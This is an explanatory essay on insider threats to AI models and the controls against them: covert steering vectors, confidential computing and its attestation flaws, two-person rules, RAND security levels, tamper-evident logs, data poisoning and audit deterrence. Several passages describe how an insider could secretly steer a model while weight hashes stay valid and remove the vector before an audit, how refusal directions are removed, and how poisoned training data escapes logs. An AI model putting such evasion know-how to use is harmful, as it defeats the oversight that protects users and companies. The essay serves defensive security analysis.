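A positive α makes the answers more cheerful and a negative one makes them gloomier. If α is too large, the text falls apart.

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that each of 13 open chat models had a single direction in its activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

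An insider could use the same method in secret. Adding the same vector to a layer's output every time is equivalent to changing the constants the layer adds at the end, so the model behaves as if somebody had edited its weights. But the hashes of the weight file and the copy in memory are still correct, because the vector is in the serving code or a configuration file. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, the vector takes up 16 kilobytes. The insider could apply it to one customer's requests and remove it before an audit.

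Steering would also be harder for users to notice than the changes to Grok's system prompt, because a vector contains no words for the model to repeat. There is no public case of an insider covertly steering a deployed model, though outsiders would be unlikely to notice one. A vector can shift a model's tone, opinions or willingness to refuse, but it would be a poor way to teach a model an elaborate plan.

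A company can look for steering by repeating some of its answers on a second machine that runs clean software. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check to find data hidden in a model's choice of words, but it should also catch a steered model, which would choose different words from the clean one. Rare steering is harder to catch. If the insider steers a fraction q of answers and the company rechecks n at random, the chance of including at least one steered answer is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If one answer in 100,000 is steered, the company needs to recheck about 300,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of including one. A large provider could afford that, but an insider who steers only a few dozen conversations would probably escape detection.

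### Scrambling and encrypting memory

Distorting activations does little to stop someone recovering prompts from them unless the distortion also ruins the model's performance. Dong and colleagues tried adding noise, deleting some of the values and storing the model's numbers less precisely. When they added enough noise to the input to push the model's score on a knowledge test below 40 per cent, they could still recover prompts almost as well as before. More noise did stop them, but it also reduced the model's answers to guesses.

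Scrambling the cache with a secret key works better, because the software can undo it. Luo and colleagues' system, KV-Cloak, multiplies each block of the cache by secret matrices and shuffles the order of its entries. The text they recovered from a protected cache was no better than random, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and the added delay was mostly below 1 per cent. This protects caches in storage or moving between machines, but it would not stop an engineer who can read the serving program's memory, where the secret matrices have to be kept.

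In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a running program's memory and its traffic to the graphics chips. The processor holds the keys, and the host's software never gets them. When the program starts, the hardware signs a measurement, in effect a hash, of the loaded software. A customer can check this signature before sending any data, a step known as attestation.

The slowdown from confidential computing depends mainly on how a company sets up the system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a modest slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger slowdown when a single H100 kept switching between models, because the hardware had to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 chips.

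| Chip and task | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| H100, running a model | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, repeatedly switching models | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| B200, running a model, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running a model, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

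Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They compared the same machine with protection on and off, which makes the figures fairly convincing, but they did not test whether the protection keeps anyone out. Nvidia also disables detailed performance tracing when protection is on so that nobody can use it to read protected memory, which must make faults harder to find.

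The technology is meant mainly to keep out the people who run the machines, such as a cloud company's administrators. It protects much less against the AI company's own engineers, who write the software that runs inside the protected memory. If that software records conversations or adds a steering vector, attestation will correctly confirm that the approved software is running. Someone independent has to read the code and check that its measurement matches. Even then, a vector that the program loads later as ordinary data would not appear in a measurement taken at launch. Luo and colleagues also describe how some providers, to serve many users quickly, deliberately keep the cache outside the protected memory, where the cloud host can read it.

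Data-centre technicians have physical access to servers as part of their job, which is a further weakness. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers used it to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, including some of the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can run AI workloads without protection while the usual checks, including those for Nvidia's chips, still succeed. SecurityWeek notes that the attacker must be able to place the device inside the machine. Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

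An attacker may not need to tamper with the server a customer intends to use. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that attestation, as commonly combined with encrypted web connections, shows what software a server runs but not which server the customer is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can silently divert a connection to a compromised machine, and that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, none of which prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI. An insider at a cloud company who controlled one compromised machine could in principle use it to read conversations meant for properly protected machines.

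## Least privilege and the two-person rule

Confidential computing can keep a cloud company's technicians out of a running model, but the AI company's own engineers and researchers still need access to do their jobs. Two older ideas limit what they can do with that access. Least privilege gives each person only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described both in 1975 and compared the two-person rule to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys.

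### Fewer copies, fewer people, less time

Strict control of one copy of the weights does not protect them if a second copy sits on a less secure server. RAND (2024) therefore recommends that a company worried about insiders keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places and prevent employees from making another copy. RAND also caps the number of people with access, because fewer people means fewer expected violations.

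Time has a similar effect. If a people begin to need access each month and each needs it for w months, then on average

L = aw

people have access at any moment, provided that access ends when the need does. With ten new people a month and two months each, L is 20. If nobody ever removes a permission, 360 people have access after three years. RAND wants all permissions to lapse unless somebody renews them. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) published non-binding plans along these lines. Staff would get temporary access to weights with the smallest possible set of permissions, after using a hardware key, giving a reason and obtaining an employee's approval.

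A company can also divide a task so that nobody can complete it alone, which security engineers call separation of duties. An engineer who can edit a checkpoint, for example, should not also control the key that signs it, or the signature will vouch for the edit. Cryptography can enforce such a division. To split a key K between two people, a trusted machine generates a random string A of the same length and computes

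B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person receives A and the other B. Each part alone looks like random noise, but A ⊕ B gives back K. If either person loses their part and no backup exists, the data are gone. RAND accepts that price at its highest level of security, where it rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key.

### Using the weights without holding the file

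Most people who work with a model need to run it or train it, and neither requires a copy of the weights. RAND suggests several kinds of interface that let researchers use the weights but make them hard to copy.

The most restrictive form of access allows only fixed operations. To fine-tune a model, for example, a researcher sends in lists of numbers that represent text, receives the final layer's output, and sends back corrections. The security team has to check that nobody can misuse these operations. Even a function that returns a single weight would let someone copy the whole model by calling it enough times.

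A more flexible interface lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data comes out. RAND gives the example of 1 gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. Even if a trillion-weight model were compressed to 125 gigabytes, one researcher would need more than ten years to extract it, but fifty would need only ten or eleven weeks. The personal quota therefore defends well against a lone thief but poorly against a group. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the model's size per year. This conflicts with the 50-account example, because fifty full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 1 per cent of a 60-terabyte model and far more than 1 per cent of most models.

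For work that fits neither interface, RAND proposes an isolated room. Engineers there can handle the weights freely on machines with no outside connection, and guards make sure no electronic device goes in or out. This relies on the weights being too large to memorize or copy onto paper, so it is less suited to protecting algorithmic secrets, which people can remember or write down.

### What a second person adds

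Suppose that each authorised person has a probability p = 0.0005 of misusing access in a given year, which is close to the rate of proven violations at the IRS. If a misuse needs two particular people and they decide independently, the probability is

p² = 0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025,

or one in four million. The rule has made misuse 2,000 times less likely.

Approvers are busy, however, and tend to trust their colleagues. If an honest approver waves through a fraction c of improper requests, the probability becomes

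p[c + (1 − c)p].

If approvers miss one improper request in ten (c = 0.1), the probability of misuse is about 0.00005, and the improvement shrinks from 2,000-fold to tenfold. Careless approval removes most of the gain because it is much more common than dishonesty. As long as c is much larger than p, the rule reduces misuse by a factor of about 1/c, however honest the staff are. To come within a factor of two of the ideal figure, an approver could miss no more than about one improper request in 2,000.

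| Second person | Probability of misuse per year | Improvement over no second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | none |
| Independent and always careful | 0.00000025 | 2,000-fold |
| Waves through one request in ten | 0.00005 | 10-fold |
| Careful, but the insider can choose the most willing of 100 colleagues | 0.000024 | 20-fold |
| Careful, but has a 1 in 100 chance of joining in if the first person is dishonest | 0.000005 | 100-fold |

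The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. An insider who can choose the approver needs only one willing colleague out of a hundred, though looking for one risks exposure. Colleagues can also share a grievance, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee knows whose approval it needs next. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, since nobody has measured how often dishonest colleagues find each other at AI companies.

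Based on the table, a company could assign approvers at random. It could also investigate refusals, because an insider who may ask again has a better than even chance of success after seven tries at c = 0.1. It could reserve the rule for a few dangerous actions, such as copying or exporting weights, so that approvers see few requests and have time to read them. Even a careful approver may still not be able to tell a researcher who needs a checkpoint for an experiment from one who means to sell it.

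To defend against states, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other engineers can see and block it. This helps when the approver is careless or somebody has taken over two employees' laptops overnight. If five engineers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a malicious change, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent.

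These controls fail if people can bypass them. RAND warns against "force submit" buttons and other ways of reaching the same files without approval. According to xAI, somebody bypassed approval to change Grok's instructions in May 2025. Colleagues can also defeat a control as a favour, as when a Google employee scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

To remove unneeded access, the IRS required managers to confirm periodically that each user still needed it, and more often for users with special privileges. On 13 July 2023, TIGTA nevertheless found that 279 of the 91,661 people with access to one or more sensitive systems (0.3 per cent) were listed in the agency's records as having left. Another 1,566 users in the criminal investigation division had access to a sensitive system although the records contained no evidence that they could log on to the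 network. The list that managers were supposed to check was therefore unreliable.

Nineteen contractors had access without a favourable decision on their latest background check. The IRS cut off eight, and the other 11 received one, so some of the problem may have been late paperwork. The agency told the inspectors that it had fully automated the removal of network access for people its personnel system listed as separated.

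Two years later the gap was much larger. In June 2025 nearly 21,500 IRS employees were on administrative leave because they had accepted an offer to resign later. About 17,000 of them could still reach the network, and more than 14,000 could use at least one sensitive system, although they had no work that required it. At first the IRS also had no policy of collecting or disabling their identity cards. These employees had not formally left, which probably explains why a process triggered by departure missed them.

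An AI company that moves a team to a new project could make the same mistake of leaving old permissions in place, because nobody has left the company and nothing prompts anyone to remove them. If access expires by default, forgotten permissions lapse. This safeguard fails if managers approve every renewal without checking whether the access is still needed.

Access that a company gives to other firms is even harder to track. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a third-party contractor. The group was reportedly able to use the model, which is less serious than obtaining its weights.

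### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study arranges these measures into five security levels, each including everything in the levels below. It based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop | What the level requires concerning insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access according to a few broad roles; a log of who opened the weights |
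| 2 | Opportunistic attackers | Weights only on servers; access for the whole relevant development team; frequent removal of unneeded permissions |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Caps on headcount; no permanent access; two approvers for sensitive code; interfaces that resist copying; screening every six months |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | No person or pair able to reach the machines without further approval; a 24-hour wait for code changes; checks like those for nuclear weapons staff |
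| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system; a completely isolated network; no second way to retrieve keys |

Some level 2 controls would hinder an employee, but RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model and calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 is the lowest level at which a company should expect to stop a disgruntled engineer. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and differed over details of the third, but they disagreed about fundamentals at levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 was enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

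The levels concern only theft. A company could satisfy much of level 3 and still let one researcher add poisoned documents to the training data unchecked. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards that treat integrity and confidentiality as equally important. These would include approval by several people and monitoring of insiders, both during and after development.

### What the companies promise

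Anthropic uses its own scale, on which "ASL-3" differs from RAND's level 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires ASL-3 security for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stated aim is strong protection against weight theft by non-state attackers.

Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that aim. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described the revision as minor. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

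The change looks larger if the policy's earlier definition of a sophisticated insider, which depended on access rather than skill, still applied, because the exclusion would then have covered almost everyone in a position to take the weights. Anthropic may well apply strict controls to those people, but the footnote concerns what the company claims the controls will achieve, and on that measure ASL-3 falls short of RAND's level 3.

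Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but its claim about insiders stayed narrow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that in two risk reports from that year, the company claims protection only against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. The paper also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that raise security requirements as models become more capable, and that all three companies say their practices protect against both internal and external adversaries. This general statement doesn't establish which insiders a company is protected against, since Anthropic makes it even though its detailed reports leave out the insiders with the most access.

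Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. RAND does not expect a company at level 2 to stop its own staff, so a company could follow the first recommendation and still leave a dangerous model open to misuse by insiders.

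These commitments are mostly voluntary, and companies revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document and did not mention the move in its explanation of the rewrite. Language models did much of the study's coding, and no second person checked it independently, but the relocation of the audit commitments is easy to verify from the texts.

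### Work on the fifth level

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving security level 5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has worked since March 2025 to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. The group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The draft's acknowledgements include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean their companies endorse it.

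The draft puts every machine with direct access to the weights in an isolated zone called a weight enclave. Only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. A physical limit on bandwidth is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails.

The company would sort staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each step. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them from the top level, would have to authorise operations on the weights.

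Thiergart and colleagues present the two-person rule partly as a way to compensate for weak vetting, because a private company cannot investigate its staff as a government can. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. But the rule offers limited protection here, because vetting that misses one recruit of a foreign intelligence service may miss a second for the same reason.

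The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. RAND had proposed a sealed device that would run a model without releasing its weights, much as banks use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys. RAND knew of no existing example, and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still listed developing one among the field's ten most important tasks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to speed up the work.

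Companies appear to be well short of level 5. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in a talk that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. She stresses in *Security* (Thiergart 2025) that this was an informal judgement. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3 in 2026. Neither estimate rests on a published audit, and Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders gives reason to doubt the higher one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that, on the present course, level 5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research, the situation the draft standard mainly addresses.

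### The researchers' objection

Researchers have good reasons to resist these controls. Much of their work needs direct access to the weights, and RAND acknowledges that none of its recommended interfaces work with popular debugging and interpretability software. Output limits are also tight for this work. One layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 16 kilobytes of activations per token, so a quota of 1 gigabyte a month would let a researcher export activations for about 61,000 tokens, while interpretability studies often use millions.

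Waiting for approval slows research by more than the hours spent waiting when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A researcher who tries five variations in a day would manage only one if each needed overnight approval. A rival with looser rules would learn five times as fast. If the careful company then falls behind, the most capable model will belong to the company with weaker security.

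Compartments can also hide misuse, because someone who sees only their own part of a project can't notice that a colleague's dataset looks odd or that a checkpoint changed overnight. Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise suggests that a rule keeping researchers away from weights and training data would also keep away many of the people best able to find a backdoor.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart, who advocates the fifth level, acknowledged that the compartments typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long, and that many key technical staff are not US citizens. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

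The objection that access controls slow down research is much stronger against some measures than against others. A company needs to copy the full weights only occasionally, for instance to set up a new data centre, so requiring several people to approve each copy causes little delay. It also blocks the most direct form of theft. Expiring permissions do not slow down anyone still on the project. A company could review a project once and grant a month of access through a limited interface, so researchers would not have to wait for approval before each experiment.

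Output limits are also less restrictive than the 61,000 tokens suggest, because researchers can run the analysis where the weights are stored and export only the results. A chart or a table of scores is a few kilobytes, even if it summarises a billion activations. The tools have to be rebuilt to work that way, however. Many experiments don't need a frontier model's weights. Most of the studies of edited weights and backdoors described earlier used open models that anyone can download, though some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

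To keep errors from going unnoticed, a company can let many people inspect data and weights inside the protected environment but allow only a few to change them or take them out of it. Compartments that stop people from seeing one another's work protect algorithmic secrets more than weights, so a company that cares mainly about weights can do without most compartments.

Free exploration of a frontier model remains the hardest case. The draft for level 5 bans interactive coding inside the enclave, which would rule out many of the ways interpretability researchers now work. RAND's isolated room would allow this work, provided that researchers travel to the room, leave their phones outside and take away only notes.

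## What access logs can and cannot show

A researcher with all the necessary approvals can still misuse their access, so companies also record what authorised people do. Investigators rely on these records to work out who opened which file, often long after the event.

### What to record

IRS rules require a log to establish what happened, when, and who or what caused it. This minimum would suit any organisation. A useful log of access to a model needs more detail than the time and the machine.

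| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer who started the job | Many jobs run under a shared account, so anyone on the team could be responsible |
| Artefact | The hash of the checkpoint | A renamed file looks like a different file |
| Action | Copied to another server | Copying a model looks the same as running it |
| Amount of data | 2 terabytes | Reading one layer looks the same as reading them all |
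| Stated purpose | An approved request to set up a new data centre | Nobody can compare the access with the work it was for |

The IRS requires up to nine fields in its access logs, including the user, the workstation, the type of event and the taxpayer's number, but none for the amount of data accessed or the purpose. TIGTA's *Compliance Data Warehouse Security Needs Improvement* (2024) treats the taxpayer's number as inapplicable to the agency's main research database, presumably because one search there can return many people's records. A log without that number shows that an analyst ran a search but not whose returns came back. After Charles Littlejohn's leak, the IRS reported that it had begun keeping copies of searches and their results, according to TIGTA's *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024). An AI company would need similar copies if its staff can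 search many users' conversations at once.

Copies of sensitive data in a log give a snooper a second place to find it, so the log needs its own access controls. In 2023 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that 18 people had access to the IRS's audit records without a valid reason. Their managers had approved the access, and the final approvers had relied on the managers' approval.

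Logs also cover only an organisation's own systems. The IRS lets staff of a congressional tax committee take sensitive data away and cannot see what happens to it afterwards. Similarly, an AI company that gives its weights to a cloud partner depends on the partner's logs to see who accesses them there.

### When the administrator can edit the log

An administrator who can edit the access log could copy a checkpoint and then delete the entry, leaving the log exactly as it would be if nothing had been copied. The administrator could also insert an entry that blames a colleague. The log is therefore weak evidence about anyone as long as the administrator is a suspect.

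The usual remedy is to send every entry immediately to a separate machine run by people without access to the weights. The IRS has a system that logs administrators' actions and can record their sessions. But TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) reports that none of the 14 approved administrator accounts on a new data platform used this system, because the system could not manage accounts outside the IRS's own network. The platform holds more than 360 million individual taxpayers' records. Its managers said that a Treasury security centre was watching the accounts, but the IRS could not produce evidence of this. An administrator account without approved access had also logged in, which the IRS attributed to a clerical error. In October 2025 the agency added a dashboard for its insider-threat staff to monitor these accounts.

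### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the one before. If eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, the software computes

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

and stores hᵢ with the entry. Say that entry 2 records a copied checkpoint and somebody changes "copied" to "viewed". The hash of entry 2 is now different. Entry 3's hash depended on the old one, so it no longer matches either, and the same is true of every later entry. Anyone who recomputes the chain can see where it first breaks.

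An administrator who controls the whole log could repair the chain by recomputing every hash after the change. At 100,000 entries a day, a year's log has 36.5 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can recompute in about a minute. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach, such as an outside auditor. If it does this every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour without leaving a mismatch. The company can also use the auditor's copy to detect that someone has deleted the most recent entries, which the chain alone wouldn't reveal because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

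A broken chain shows that somebody changed the log but not what the original entry was, so the company also needs a second copy of the log. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping training data on write-once drives, which physically prevent changes. The same drives would also suit logs.

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it. For example, chaining would have preserved the false badge record in the Linwei Ding case. It also can't reveal events that were never recorded, so the chain stays intact if an engineer copies weights from a server that keeps no log.

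### The tax agency's missing records

Missing records have been a much bigger problem at the IRS than altered ones. The agency first reported its audit trails as a serious weakness in 1997. More than twenty years later, TIGTA's *Most Internal Revenue Service Applications Do Not Have Sufficient Audit Trails* (2020) reported that inspectors had trouble finding out which applications held sensitive data. One office's list had 155, a list compiled from business units had 167, and the privacy office's had 48. The inspectors eventually settled on 67 applications that should have been sending records to a central store for detecting unauthorised access.

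Only six of the 67 sent complete and accurate records. Another 30 sent deficient records, and 31 sent none. The deficient records lacked details such as whether an action had succeeded, which network address it came from, and which taxpayer and tax period it concerned. An investigator might learn that an employee had opened a return but not whose it was.

The IRS then replaced its central store and connected many more systems. By June 2023, 231 of the 356 systems that needed logs were sending them, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Improved Audit Trail Collection* (2023). The inspectors took one day's records from seven of the connected systems and checked whether each record had reached the store. Four systems passed. For the other three, 2, 47 and 51 per cent of the records were missing from the store, because staff had set up only 15 of 25 log servers to forward them. The fault lasted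 nine months, and officials said they did not check whether all the records had arrived. Seven systems are too few to estimate how common such gaps were.

The IRS fixed those servers. It also told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that 37 of the 356 systems did not need logs after all, and that 318 of the remaining 319 were compliant by the end of September 2023. That would be a very large improvement, but in February 2024 TIGTA was still testing whether the new logs were complete, accurate and usable.

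Later inspections found that collecting logs had not solved the problem. The research database had been sending its records to the store since August 2022, but when TIGTA asked in November 2023, the responsible team was not reviewing any of the events that the rules marked for prompt attention. A manager blamed a miscommunication. For several months in 2023, the store showed no logins to the database because a script looked for them under the wrong file name. Searches covering more than 90 days also gave incomplete results. In November 2024, the IRS moved its asset-management system to the cloud but did not connect it to the store. MeriTalk reported that the store's staff told inspectors they had not known the system existed.

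Some of the IRS's access records evidently show who opened which file, because inspectors could count both the suspicious accesses and the employees who made them. In October 2026 they reported that 52 employees had made 86 suspicious accesses to 30 taxpayers' records, according to *IRS Workers Snooped Through Private Tax Records* (Puri, 2026). The accesses took place from 2022 through 2025, and the taxpayers included celebrities, officials and business leaders, according to Political Wire's *IRS Employees Looked at Celebrities’ Tax Records* (2026).

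An AI company has far fewer systems to track than the IRS, but it could make the same mistakes whenever a team starts a new cluster or renames a file. One easy precaution is to have a trusted employee occasionally make a forbidden but harmless access. If the log doesn't record the access, or nobody asks about it, the company has found a gap that a thief could use.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

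Nobody can read 100,000 log entries a day, so companies use software to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose that one of those 100,000 accesses is malicious, and that the software flags 99 per cent of malicious accesses and only 0.1 per cent of honest ones. On an average day it flags 0.99 malicious accesses and

99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

honest ones, or about 100 false alarms for each true one. If each takes ten minutes to check, two people will spend their whole working day on them. They will also get used to finding nothing, which makes it easier to dismiss the one that matters.

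The same calculation in terms of odds shows what would help:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if malicious ÷ chance if honest).

Here the odds start at 1 to 99,999. Multiplying them by the ratio in brackets, which is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, brings them to about 1 to 101. Another piece of evidence would multiply the odds again by its own ratio, provided its errors are independent of the software's.

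Requiring people to state a purpose for each access can help distinguish malicious accesses from honest ones. Suppose 1 per cent of honest accesses and 80 per cent of malicious ones match no approved request (these figures, and those below, are invented). An honest access might fail to match because somebody mistyped a number. A mismatch would then be 80 times as likely for a malicious access as for an honest one. Network records can provide further evidence. If 2 per cent of honest accesses and 90 per cent of malicious ones coincide with an unapproved transfer out of the company, such a transfer is 45 times as likely to accompany a malicious access as an honest one.

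| What raises an alarm | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the malicious access | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Software, and no matching request | 1 | 79% | 44% |
| Software, and an unapproved transfer | 2 | 89% | 31% |
| All three | 0.02 | 71% | 97% |

The extra conditions cause the company to miss more malicious accesses. That seems a good trade if the alternative is more alarms than anyone has time to check properly.

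One malicious access a day is also far more than a company should expect. If there were only one a year, the software alone would raise about 37,000 false alarms for each malicious access it caught. With all three conditions, the company would get about seven false alarms a year, few enough to investigate thoroughly.

The independence assumption is optimistic. The software flags an engineer who repairs a server at three in the morning, and that engineer may well have skipped the access request too. If 20 per cent of the falsely flagged accesses lacked a matching request, instead of 1 per cent, there would still be 20 false alarms a day, and only 4 per cent of alarms would be real.

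A stated purpose also has to be one that software can check. "Research" fits almost any access, but a support worker who opens a user's conversation could enter a complaint number, and the software could confirm that the complaint came from that user. TIGTA found that the IRS had no written rule on which systems required a justification, because each system's owner decided.

Even good alarms need staff and tools to follow them up. The IRS team that reviewed logs covered 141 systems and, until May 2024, could export events only one at a time. Reviews of query logs did uncover some of the NSA's known cases of misuse.

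### Copying, editing and poisoning

Access logs record the copying of weights, which is the act a company wants to prevent, and complete copies are rare enough to check by hand. If a company makes ten a day, one person can read all ten entries and phone the engineers responsible, without detection software.

A direct edit to a finished checkpoint is nearly as easy to log. Only a few kinds of job should overwrite one, so the company can check each write against a list of approved training runs.

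Poisoned data is much harder to spot because it can be added during ordinary, approved work. For example, a researcher assigned to improve a model's medical answers might add documents to a dataset. The log would correctly record the researcher's name, the dataset, the addition and an approved purpose. The entry would be the same if 250 of those documents had been written to plant a backdoor. They would total roughly a megabyte, compared with 2 terabytes for a checkpoint, so the volume of data wouldn't look suspicious either. Since the entry is as likely to come from an honest researcher as from a malicious one, the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and the odds don't change.

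Somebody has to examine the documents to tell the difference. An insider can also weaken the filter that screens training data, which might appear in the log as a routine, approved code change. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting samples that the filter is known to catch. If the filter starts letting them through, something has changed, regardless of the reason recorded in the log.

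Logs become much more useful once other evidence has exposed a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record every change and filter applied to training data, the web address and date of each public document, and which model wrote each synthetic one. For each new model deployed, they also want a record of who approved it, how the company tested it and how it was supposed to behave. With these records, investigators could trace the poisoned documents to the person who added them and check what else that person had changed.

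This works only if the company still has the records. A backdoor might stay hidden for years, so keeping logs for 90 days would not be enough. The log entries take up little storage. At 500 bytes each, 100,000 entries a day come to about 18 gigabytes a year. Old versions of the datasets take up far more space, but investigators would need them to see what was changed, since the logs show only who changed it. Even a complete record can't establish intent. The engineer it names may have written the poisoned documents or imported them in good faith from a contractor.

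## Whether the prospect of an audit deters

Access logs help investigators after an offence, but they may also prevent one if employees expect somebody to read them. Organisations that can't tightly restrict access depend on this deterrent effect. A hospital, for example, can't make a doctor wait for approval in an emergency, so it lets staff open most records and checks the logs afterwards.

### The deterrence condition

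Suppose an employee would gain B from misusing their access, whether in money or in satisfied curiosity. Let F be what the punishment would cost them and p the chance that somebody catches and punishes them. The expected penalty is p times F, so the threat deters a person who weighs costs against benefits when

pF > B.

Dividing both sides by F gives p > B/F, so the chance of punishment must exceed B/F to deter misuse. If a support worker would pay $200 to read an ex-partner's conversations, and losing the job would cost them $100,000, any chance above 1 in 500 is enough. Deterrence depends on the employee's own estimate of p, so a secret audit may catch people but won't deter them.

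Doubling p raises the expected penalty, pF, as much as doubling F does. The economist Becker (1974) showed in *Crime and Punishment* that if offenders cared only about the expected penalty, few checks and harsh punishments would cost society least, because catching people is expensive. But offenders may also care about risk. In Becker's model, a 10 per cent rise in p deters more than a 10 per cent rise in F only if offenders like taking risks, and less if they dislike it. People with experience of the courts commonly thought that p mattered more, and Becker pointed out that, in his model, this implied that offenders like taking risks.

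### Why certainty matters more than severity

A simpler explanation is that getting caught is costly even before any punishment. In *Deterrence*, Nagin, a criminologist, argues that an arrest alone can bring the censure of family and friends and a loss of social standing. Let d be the chance of getting caught, C the cost of that alone, and s the chance that punishment follows. The expected cost of an offence is then

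d(C + sF).

Doubling d doubles the whole expression, while doubling F doubles only the second part. If C is $50,000, s is one half and F is $100,000, doubling the penalty raises the expected cost by 50 per cent and doubling the chance of getting caught raises it by 100 per cent. This result does not depend on insiders being risk-seeking.

Nagin bases his view largely on studies that separate the threat of prison from its other effects. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of comparable people with one serious conviction, a modest effect for such a harsh penalty. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida did not fall detectably at 18, when adult penalties begin. By contrast,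 an imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.

Nagin infers that raising the chance of getting caught deters a good deal of crime, while lengthening an already long sentence deters little. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Getting caught must still have unpleasant consequences, because an audit that always caught people but never led to any would soon stop deterring them.

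Most of this evidence concerns young men or people who had already been arrested. Salaried staff have more standing to lose, so the prospect of being discovered should by itself deter them more.
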